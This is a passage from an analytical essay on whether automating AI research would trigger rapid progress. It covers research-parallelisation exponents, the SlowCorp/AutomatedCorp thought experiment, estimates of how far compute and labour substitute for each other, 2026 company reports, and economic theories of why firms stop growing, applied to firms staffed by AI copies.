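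The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, existing knowledge makes the next advance easier, and if it is negative, each new idea takes more work because researchers have already found the easy ones. Some earlier growth models in effect set both exponents to 1, so that a constant number of researchers produced steady exponential growth and a larger number produced faster growth. Jones argued that industrialised economies did not fit this, because research had expanded enormously while growth rates had not risen.

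In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about AI companies, the AI forecasters Greenblatt and Lifland assume that λ is about 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 employees and about 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. They meant the lower value as an aggressive allowance for the penalty in a very large workforce. A 50-fold increase in workers is worth about 15.5 times the effort if λ is 0.7 (50^0.7) and 3.2 times if it is 0.3 (50^0.3).

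If the workforce is constant, φ does not affect the factor by which extra researchers shorten the time to reach a given level of technology, because the larger workforce progresses faster by the same factor at every level along the way. A goal that would take a field 50 years would take 50 times as many researchers 3.2 years at λ = 0.7, or 15.5 years at λ = 0.3. φ does affect how long the original workforce would take to reach the goal, and how fast progress continues afterwards.

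Speed enters the equation differently from the number of researchers. If every researcher thinks and works *k* times as fast, and nothing else holds them up, the whole process runs *k* times as fast. There is no duplication to subtract because no researchers were added. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore keep serial time separate from headcount.

Counting extra speed as extra workers can produce large errors. Fifty times as many researchers working at 50 times the speed would make progress 773 times as fast at λ = 0.7 and 162 times as fast at λ = 0.3. Treating them as 2,500 times as many workers at normal speed gives only 239 times at λ = 0.7 and 10 times at λ = 0.3. None of these figures is a forecast, because they leave out the computing power and experiments that AI research also needs.

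The same exponents can be applied to the Navier–Stokes run, though they were not meant for a single project. At λ = 0.7, 10,000 agents would accomplish as much as about 630 whose efforts added up perfectly, and the 4,000 years would shrink to about 250. At λ = 0.3, the 4,000 years would shrink to about six.

### What the historical record shows

The best-known evidence on φ is about how much research it takes to keep technology improving at a steady rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In an earlier version (2017), they found that US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity, meaning the growth rate of the economy's overall efficiency per unit of research effort, had fallen 41-fold. At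 that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. They found similar declines for most crops and medical technologies, though one of their measures for cotton showed an improvement.

When Bloom and colleagues say ideas are getting "harder to find", they are measuring ideas by percentage growth. They admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" An OECD review essay found considerable agreement that, by this measure, steady progress has required more and more research. People disagree more about what the measure means.

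To compare fields, economists usually divide Jones's equation by *A*. The growth rate then depends on *L*^λ × *A*^(−β), where β is 1 − φ and a higher β means growth becomes harder to sustain as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 0.2 for computer chips, so φ is 0.8. For the US economy, the 2020 version of their paper estimates a β of about 3.1, so φ is about −2.1. Chips needed 18 times as many researchers because they improved so quickly, by about 35 per cent a year, not because new ideas became harder to find unusually fast.

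All of those values assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues gave several reasons for this choice, including that economists have "no consensus" on the right value. They also recalculated their results with λ = 0.75, which reduced the annual decline in research productivity across the economy from 5.3 to 4.1 per cent. At λ = 0.3, an 18-fold increase in chip researchers is only a 2.4-fold increase in effective effort, so productivity per unit of effective effort would have fallen by a factor of 2.4 instead of 18. The same history can therefore mean that ideas became much harder to find or that researchers increasingly got in each other's way.

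These explanations are hard to separate statistically because research effort and technology have both risen fairly steadily. When two quantities grow exponentially together, researchers can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate both exponents from the US data that Bloom and colleagues had used. The two series were so closely correlated that 67 years of data gave about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent years would.

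Erdil and colleagues' best estimate of λ was 1.33, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. But the standard error was 0.82, so the data are compatible with almost any plausible value. They could not even rule out zero, which would mean that adding researchers makes no difference. Few people believe that, and Erdil and colleagues suspect that the measure of research effort may be flawed.

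They got a clearer answer from Stockfish, a free chess program, because its testing effort varied more independently of its progress. Its developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other. The estimated λ was 0.39 (standard error 0.08), so doubling the number of tests made progress about 31 per cent faster. This is the most precise estimate here, but it measures effort by the number of tests machines ran, not the number of researchers. It could also be biased if the developers ran more tests whenever they had promising ideas.

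*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour, and lower in studies that covered only rich countries. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias, where journals favour certain results.

| λ | Source of the value | Effort from 2 times the workers | From 50 times | From 10,000 times |
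|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main assumption of Bloom and colleagues | 2.00 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | Alternative calculation by Bloom and colleagues; also used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.68 | 19 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | Assumed by Greenblatt and Lifland up to 4,000 workers | 1.62 | 15.5 | 630 |
| 0.39 | Stockfish tests, from Erdil and colleagues | 1.31 | 4.6 | 36 |
| 0.3 | Assumed by Greenblatt and Lifland beyond 4,000 workers | 1.23 | 3.2 | 16 |
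| 0.2 | Average found by Sequeira and Neves | 1.15 | 2.2 | 6 |

The choice of λ matters only moderately when the workforce doubles, but it changes the answer by a factor of more than a thousand when the workforce grows 10,000-fold. No human field has grown that much in a few years, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that these models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour. The equation could also have the wrong shape. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version in which progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so each doubling adds the same amount. Going from 4,000 researchers to 200,000 would then make progress only about 47 per cent faster.

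### When a field gets too large to follow

Duplication is only one reason a larger field may not progress in proportion to its size. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 90 million papers in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) and argued that a flood of papers can make it harder for new ideas to get noticed. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades* summarises their finding that as a field receives more investment and publishes more, new papers become less likely to gain a large share of its citations, and the field "becomes ossified".

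A plausible explanation is that scientists have limited time to read, so when there are too many new papers, they rely on the ones everybody already knows. A good idea may then be published without changing what anyone works on.

Ossification is a different problem from the duplicated effort that λ is usually taken to describe. When two researchers make the same discovery, one person's effort is wasted, but the field still has the discovery. In an ossified field, a discovery may be published and have no effect.

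Citations are an imperfect measure of progress, however. A mature field might keep citing the same papers because they are right, and large fields are often mature. The finding is consistent with λ falling as fields grow, as Greenblatt and Lifland assume, but doesn't provide a value for λ.

AIs can read far more than people, which should make this problem less severe. But it may not disappear, because a million instances could also write far more, and somebody would have to decide which results the others should build on.

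### Does a human λ apply to copies?

Some of the loss in human research comes from hiring. If a field recruits its best people first, it has to accept less able ones as it grows. Suppose a field doubles in size and the newcomers are half as productive as the existing members. Total effort rises by only 50 per cent, so an estimate based on headcount gives a λ of about 0.58, even if nobody duplicates work. Real differences between researchers may be large. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, estimated from a survey of American professors that research productivity is highly skewed. The ten-thousandth copy of an AI model is as able as the first, so adding copies avoids this part of the loss.

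But some estimates of λ already account for part of the difference in ability between recruits. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by wages, which gives less weight to recruits who earn less. Raising a λ estimated this way because copies are equally able would repeat part of that correction. Some increase may still be right, since wages don't track research ability exactly.

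Copies may also avoid the duplicated work that competition causes. Rival firms often pursue the same invention in secret, each hoping to patent it first. A company can give each of its copies a different task and share every result among them, but it can't do this for copies its competitors run.

However, identical workers are more likely to have the same idea. Suppose a hundred researchers each pick one of a hundred promising approaches at random. On average, they will try 63 different approaches. If the researchers are copies that all prefer the same ten approaches, they will try only those ten. If a coordinator assigns the approaches, they will try all hundred, whether or not they are copies. So whether copies have a higher λ than humans depends heavily on how well someone can list the approaches in advance, which is easier for testing software than for proving a new theorem. Greenblatt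 and Lifland recognise that a lack of diversity could make AIs worse as a group than the people they match individually, but assume for their thought experiment that developers have solved this.

Rapid growth could also lower λ. Bloom and colleagues expected duplication to be worse when a field doubles within a year than when it doubles gradually. Human fields usually have decades to divide into specialities, but an AI company could multiply its research workforce within months. A λ measured over decades may therefore overstate how much the extra workers add at first.

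No value of λ captures what happens when a model lacks a necessary ability. For any λ above zero, enough workers can produce any desired rate of progress. The standard models similarly imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His model separates the share of research tasks an AI can do from the amount of work it does on them, so more copies increase only the amount of work.

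There is little direct evidence from AIs. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), automated laboratories wrote papers and built on each other's findings to raise a model's accuracy on a benchmark. One laboratory alone reached 78.2 per cent after 40 papers, while three in parallel reached 79.8 per cent after 120 papers. The three reached given levels of accuracy sooner, but sometimes ran similar experiments before they could learn of each other's results.

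Tripling the number of papers therefore added 1.6 percentage points. That gain can't be converted into a value for λ, because each extra point may be harder to gain than the last. To measure λ for AI agents, someone would have to give the same problems to teams of very different sizes and compare how long each team takes to solve them.

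## How much faster would research go with an automated workforce?

If AIs could do everything an AI company's researchers do, the company would have a much larger and faster staff but the same computers. In 2025 Greenblatt and Lifland used their slow-corporations thought experiment to estimate how much faster such a company's research would go. They compared three imaginary companies, each with 10 million H100-years of computing power, where one H100-year is one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year.

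| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's staff after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

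NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AIs have replaced its staff. AutomatedCorp does 50 years of work in one calendar year because each AI works 50 times as fast as a person. Its ten million chips do as much computing in that year as 200,000 chips would in 50 years, so the table lists 200,000 chips for AutomatedCorp. The 50-fold speedup combines faster thinking with a factor of three from working around the clock and further gains from better coordination and from sharing work with weaker models.

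Chips are much scarcer for AutomatedCorp's researchers than for NormalCorp's. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that an AI researcher needs about ten H100s to run at full speed, so AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers use a fifth of its chips. They also assume that better algorithms have cut the compute needed to train a model roughly as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to 15,000 H100-hours. The remaining chips could train about 4.7 million such models in a calendar year, or 23 per researcher. Each researcher does 50 years of work in that year, so this is about one model for every two years of work. Each of NormalCorp's 4,000 people could train four such models a day with the same algorithms.

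### From slower workers to faster ones

The argument has four steps:

1. SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp did in its week.
2. The change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the change from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Working time rises 50-fold in both cases, ability rises in both, and the workforce grows 50-fold instead of fivefold.
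3. There is no particular reason why today's researchers should be at a point where losing speed and numbers would cost a lot but gaining them would bring little.
4. AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The best guess is about 20 times.

Greenblatt and Lifland defend the third step by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, whose AI researchers are all only as good as our median ones, and who have as much computing power as we do. These aliens would be wrong to expect little from automating their research, because the change would look much like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Without direct evidence about how research responds to more or better labour, we can't rule out that we are in the same position.

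*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes a simpler version of the argument, that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if the field had only a tenth of today's researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect automation to speed up research only a little. Greenblatt and Lifland mainly want to challenge people who believe both that SlowCorp would be badly hampered and that AutomatedCorp would be hardly any faster than NormalCorp.

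Their 20-fold estimate applies only to progress in algorithms. AI also improves because companies train models on more chips, and automating research doesn't directly supply more chips. If automation sped up algorithmic research more than 20-fold, they would expect at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in the first year.

The guess that research would go 20 times as fast already allows for limits other than labour. If labour were all that mattered and λ, the parallelisation exponent, were 0.3, then by the previous section's arithmetic, 50 times as many workers, each 50 times as fast, would make research 162 times as fast, about eight times the guess.

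### Are the two steps really alike?

Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons why AutomatedCorp might gain less than SlowCorp loses. One is that very large workforces lose more to duplicated effort. The table already allows for this by making AutomatedCorp 50 times larger than NormalCorp but SlowCorp only five times smaller. With the values of λ they assume, the two changes in headcount have effects of about the same size.

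A week may also be an unnaturally short time for human work. People need time to get started and to switch between tasks, so they may get more than 50 times as much done in a year as in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead, with the same total computing power. They add that 50 years might be more than 50 times as useful as one year, but concede that, given how people work, cutting a year to a week probably hurts more than extending it to 50 years helps.

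The table also treats talent unevenly. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, including the few exceptional people who may matter most. AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of NormalCorp's best researchers but has nobody better than them. If a handful of outstanding researchers produce most of the progress, SlowCorp loses more than AutomatedCorp gains. Greenblatt and Lifland say that a fair comparison would make AutomatedCorp's best researchers as far above today's best as today's best are above the median. They left this version out because superhuman researchers are harder to imagine, and because they expect the first automated workforce to consist of many researchers at the level of the best humans. That expectation is reasonable, but building the comparison on it biases the result towards a high estimate of the speedup.

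Another objection is that companies already balance spending on staff against spending on chips, so adding far more labor would speed up research only a little. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water, where a hundredth of the water would shrink the harvest greatly but a hundred times the water would hardly increase it. They doubt that AI research is like this. Companies can't hire people who think much faster, so they haven't already raised thinking speed to the point where more would be useless. The computing power used in AI research has also grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and progress did not stop for lack of people.

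### Hardware that nobody could use in a week

Several readers thought SlowCorp was slow for the wrong reason. One pointed out that it has 625,000 chips per researcher and no obvious way to use them. Companies normally spend months training a large model, so SlowCorp could not complete a normal training run in its week.

This reader divided SlowCorp's handicap into two parts. SlowCorp has less labour, which is the reverse of AutomatedCorp's situation, and it uses research methods that people developed for a very different ratio of staff to chips. AutomatedCorp's methods would be just as badly suited to its own ratio at first, although it would have plenty of labour to redesign them.

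On this view, the fair comparison is with a SlowCorp in a world that had always had few, slow researchers and many chips. Engineers there would have learned to finish training runs in a day and to automate much of the search for good settings. The reader expected that world to progress more slowly than ours but much faster than the original SlowCorp, and couldn't say by how much.

Another reader proposed giving all three companies the same 50 years, with 200,000 chips each. SlowCorp's 800 people would work one four-hour session a year, NormalCorp's 4,000 people would work one month a year, and AutomatedCorp's researchers would work continuously. The total hours would be about the same as in the original, but experiments could now run between SlowCorp's sessions. The reader thought this SlowCorp would achieve much more than the original, though still far less than AutomatedCorp.

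Greenblatt replied that the original version is meant to exclude hardware delays. One can imagine SlowCorp with chips, networks and deliveries all 50 times as fast. The reader agreed but found it hard to set aside the intuition that hardware would hold SlowCorp back. This weakens the first step of the argument, because the claim that SlowCorp would do at least ten times worse rests on intuition alone. If part of that intuition comes from imagining unusable hardware, the fair figure is lower than ten.

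### How far can thinking replace computing power?

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a *constant-elasticity production function*. For AI research it can be written

*F* = (*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*L* is the amount of research labour, *K* is the computing power available for experiments and *F* is the research effort they produce together. All three equal 1 at today's levels. The weight *a* reflects how much labour matters relative to computing power, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually report the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits *F*.

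With equal weights and ρ = −1, the formula becomes *F* = 2 ÷ (1/*L* + 1/*K*). If computing power stays at 1, ten times the labour raises research effort to 1.82 and a thousand times the labour raises it to 1.998. Unlimited labour can at most double it. The formula then matches Amdahl's law for a project in which half the work cannot be divided.

A toy calculation compares the three companies, which all have the same total computing power. After the allowance for parallel work, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much effective labour as NormalCorp, and SlowCorp has about a 160th as much. The table shows the results if labour and computing power have equal weights.

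| ρ | σ | SlowCorp is slower by a factor of | AutomatedCorp is faster by a factor of | Most that unlimited labour could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.4 | 47 | No limit |
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 13 | No limit |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 27 | 5.9 | 16 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 81 | 2.0 | 2 times |

The two factors in each row multiply to 160, so the worse SlowCorp does, the less AutomatedCorp gains. Greenblatt and Lifland argue the opposite, that a badly hampered SlowCorp implies a very fast AutomatedCorp. Who is right depends on why SlowCorp does badly. If the reason is that labour matters a lot (a high *a*), both the loss and the gain are large, and their argument works. But if the reason is that SlowCorp's chips are useless without people to plan the experiments, AutomatedCorp's people could be just as useless without chips.

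The alien example doesn't settle this. In the bottom row of the table, the aliens would gain 81-fold from becoming like us, but we would gain at most twofold from the next step of the same size.

Company budgets give some evidence about labour's weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending shows how much a small increase in that input adds to research effort. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. With a weight of a third and ρ = −1, unlimited labour would make research only 1.5 times as fast. But salaries show the value of hiring more people, and Greenblatt and Lifland are right that companies can't hire people who are 50 times faster. Faster workers don't duplicate each other's efforts as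 extra workers do, so the true weight is probably higher than a third.

### Attempts to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies shift strongly towards computing power when its relative price falls, the two inputs are probably substitutes. The estimate, based on 27 yearly observations, was 2.58. By that estimate, AutomatedCorp's limited chips would not put a ceiling on its progress.

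They then tried a second model, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models had grown so quickly that the price of each large experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without more large experiments.

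The two estimates disagree because they count computing power differently. Suppose a company gets ten times as many chips and makes its largest model ten times as big. It has ten times the computing power for experiments but can run no more full-size experiments than before. A reader of the slow-corporations essay made the same point against the claim that research had already absorbed a ten-million-fold increase in computing power, arguing that the number of large experiments had grown far less.

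The speedup depends heavily on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, reports that they were unsure, and that some new algorithms work at large scale but not small. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu found that this doesn't change σ if the factor stays at a thousand. But AIs that got steadily better at drawing conclusions from small experiments would loosen the limit on research speed over time.

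The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which about 90 per cent of research and development computing went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would bias the estimates only if the true ratio varied. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the error could be serious in their second model, because their assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

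They checked the results by leaving out years, using DeepMind alone and recalculating prices, and describe the results as qualitatively similar each time. But in one check, which used a different method of pricing computing power, the first model's estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. In the toy calculation with equal weights, that change would reduce AutomatedCorp's speed from about 55 times NormalCorp's to about 9 times.

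No newer study has resolved the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on computing power mixed. Tadepalli, who models the range of research tasks that AIs can do, leaves limits on experiments to future work. Cunningham and colleagues say the best test would be for a company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of some human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

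### What companies saw in 2026

No company has yet replaced its researchers, so none is an AutomatedCorp. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will have a system that sets its own research questions. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so some effect on the speed of research might be visible.

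AIs are certainly doing more of the work. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

At Google DeepMind, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute as of September. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI produced 91.3 per cent of code changes, but that the company counted a change as autonomous only if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Just 11.9 per cent met that standard. The 88 per cent therefore does not measure how much of the work people did. It includes changes that took an engineer three short messages instead of a day of programming, as well as changes where the engineer rewrote the central part by hand.

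On 29 November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the company's recent progress and faster launches (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that self-improvement runs on its own.

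None of these reports measures how much faster research has become. Writing code faster saves little time if researchers are mostly waiting for experiments. Releasing models more often doesn't necessarily mean the best model improves faster, especially when the four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the effect is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, this happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That works out at 9 per cent a point, less than the model requires, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers'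 figure is very likely an overestimate. However, they also think the gain per point has been rising.

The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that, over the long run, algorithms improve by the same percentage as research effort increases. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates that the improvement is 1.2 to 1.9 times the increase in effort. At 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, slightly below the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, although the two papers may not measure research effort in the same way. If these higher returns persisted after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

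### Better experiments, and waiting for them

AIs could ease a shortage of computing power by choosing better experiments, and some evidence suggests that their research decisions are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Those percentages don't measure how much computing power the better decisions would save.

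Suppose better choices let a company learn twice as much from the same computing power. In the production function, this has the same effect as doubling the company's computing power for experiments. With equal weights and ρ = −1, the most that unlimited labour could achieve would rise from twice today's rate to four times, even with a fixed number of chips.

Other parts of research may still hold progress back. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies agents' weak performance on open-ended work as an unresolved bottleneck, but doesn't settle whether AIs need to do this work to improve themselves. If they do, even speeding up other work a hundredfold would have only a small effect overall. OpenAI says coding and running experiments are getting faster at its own laboratory, and expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the important bottlenecks. It adds that computing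 power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

More efficient experiments can still take a long time. A leading company's training run can last three months or more, in which time a researcher working 50 times as fast as a person would do 12.5 years of work. Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving a model after its main training instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also treats training time and fixed computing power as the two main obstacles. It concludes that they would slow progress, but AIs could still plausibly produce dramatically better successors within months.

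Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher, considers waiting for experiments the main limit. In the interview with Patel, as 许 reports in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, he explained that mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, so OpenAI's agents could work on the Navier–Stokes problem without waiting for anything. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, have to train models and often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. Brown does not expect research to become 100 times as fast overnight. He thinks even a threefold speed-up would be very large, since progress is already exponential, and he doesn't rule out a speed-up as small as 50 per cent or as large as tenfold.

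Patel also asked Brown about the reverse of AutomatedCorp's problem, in which OpenAI has a hundredth of its computing power but employs the smartest people in the world. Brown agreed that OpenAI would make noticeably less progress, but not a hundred times less. This suggests he thinks better thinking can replace at least some computing power.

Brown's threefold figure doesn't directly contradict Greenblatt and Lifland's 20, because he was forecasting how fast AI research will go, not the output of 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed. But a modest disagreement about substitution would be enough to explain the difference. In the toy calculation with equal weights, AutomatedCorp would be three times as fast as NormalCorp if σ were about 0.63, and 20 times as fast if σ were about 1.17. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ are roughly zero and 2.58, one below that range and one above it.

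## Could a firm made of copies outgrow the limits of human firms?

AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers in one company, and the parallelisation exponent λ accounts for whatever they lose by working together. Economists have studied such losses in ordinary firms since the 1930s to explain what limits firm size. Canback points out in *Limits of Firm Size* that if being large had no disadvantages, industries would keep concentrating until only one firm remained. Human firms stop growing long before that, but several writers have argued that whatever limits them would not limit a firm whose workers are all copies of one AI.

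### Why human firms stop growing

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that firms exist, even where prices can direct all work, because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for every job. An employer replaces those contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. He answered that organising work inside a firm also has a cost, which rises as the firm grows. Each additional activity may be harder to organise than the last, and the person in charge may fail to put people and materials where they are most useful. Economists called these problems "diminishing returns to management". A firm should therefore grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or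 leaving it to another firm. Coase expected the limit to come sooner when a firm's activities were far apart, differed greatly from one another or faced frequent price changes.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, linked the rising cost of a growing firm to its number of ranks. A manager can supervise only a limited number of people, so a larger firm needs more layers of managers, and each layer distorts the information that passes through it. If every manager directs ten people and each rank carries out 90 per cent of what the rank above intended, the staff of a ten-worker firm do 90 per cent of what the owner wants. A firm of a million workers has six ranks below the owner, so its staff do only 53 per cent. Each new rank multiplies the workforce by ten but useful work by only nine, so the wages paid for each unit of useful work rise by 11 per cent, and at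 some point smaller competitors become cheaper.

Later economists disagreed about how strict this limit is. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that it depends on how managers supervise. The height of the hierarchy places no limit on the size of the firm if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work, but it may if they can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, let the quality of communication between ranks change over time, and used a simulation to argue that hierarchies plausibly become uncontrollable and stay that way.

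Large firms have some employees who would rather do something else and others who try hard but misunderstand their instructions, and better supervision mainly helps with the first group. In an example from Imas and colleagues, two people who build and document a piece of software side by side can keep the whole design in mind. Twenty people in several subteams spend more time in meetings, lose meaning each time they hand work over, and start to pursue their own subteam's goals. Workers with identical aims would avoid the conflict between goals, but they might still spend more time in meetings and lose meaning in handoffs.

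### The case for firms of copies

Carl Shulman made an early version of the argument for *emulations*, hypothetical programs that reproduce how particular human brains work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argued that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He extended the idea to other intelligent software in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

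Most of the advantages come from copying and deleting workers. A company could save the state of a worker when she is rested, focused and at her most productive. For each short task, it could start a copy from that state and delete the copy once the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For longer jobs, the company could save a new state after the worker had learned what the job required. It could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods and make the next generation from those that did best.

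Copying would also keep workers from pursuing private aims. The company could test one saved state exhaustively for loyalty and then copy it as often as it liked. Experience might change a copy's values, but a member of a superorganism would consent to deletion before that happened. Shulman imagined saved states copied billions of times to staff a bureaucracy whose members' values never diverge.

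Language models already work a little like this, because every new instance starts from the same weights, the numbers fixed by training. But it starts without what earlier instances learned while working, except what they recorded in notes.

Dai (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about AI companies in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Many industries would benefit from larger firms, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number. Dai attributes most of this cost to differences in what people value. Employees pursue their own careers, managers spend money on monitoring them, and useful deals fall through because each side hides what it knows. If every worker is an AI trying to do what the chief executive wants, the workers can ask each other what they know and get honest answers.

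Larger firms could also set better prices internally. A monopoly that sells parts to another monopoly normally charges more than the parts cost to make, so the buyer uses too few of them. If the two merge, one division can charge the other only what the parts cost to make. Dai saw no efficiency reason to stop short of having one AI run the whole economy.

Dwarkesh Patel gives the most detailed picture, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review all the code and handle all the negotiations with the same judgement. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned. Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for this one role, because its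 decisions affect the whole company.

An AI firm could also copy a team that works well together, or copy itself. Human firms can't do this, because their culture and know-how are in their employees' heads. Patel therefore expects AI firms to evolve much faster than human ones, as successful firms multiply and others disappear. He was 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

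| | What a firm could copy | What the copies could share or merge | Human limits this would ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | A worker in her most productive state, with tested loyalties | Stable aims and the results of training experiments | Tiredness, training costs and changing loyalties |
| Dai | An AI that tries to do what one person wants | Aims and private information | Costs caused by differences in values |
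| Patel | Top workers, managers, whole teams and the firm itself | Knowledge, through summaries, internal representations or changes to the weights | Scarce talent, limited managerial attention and information lost between ranks |

Shared aims are the best-supported part of this case, but they may not be enough. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that he had struggled in large companies because the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not because of conflicting aims. Explaining such a plan could take a lot of effort even when everyone is loyal.

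Dai answered that a loyal firm could avoid most of the explaining. It could run each division like a separate company, with the chief executive stepping in only on the rare occasions when coordinating divisions brought a gain. Shah became more convinced that conflicting aims were the larger problem. But Dai's solution suits a conglomerate better than a single project. The teams designing an aircraft's wing and engine can't work like separate companies that rarely talk.

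### Competence and coordination

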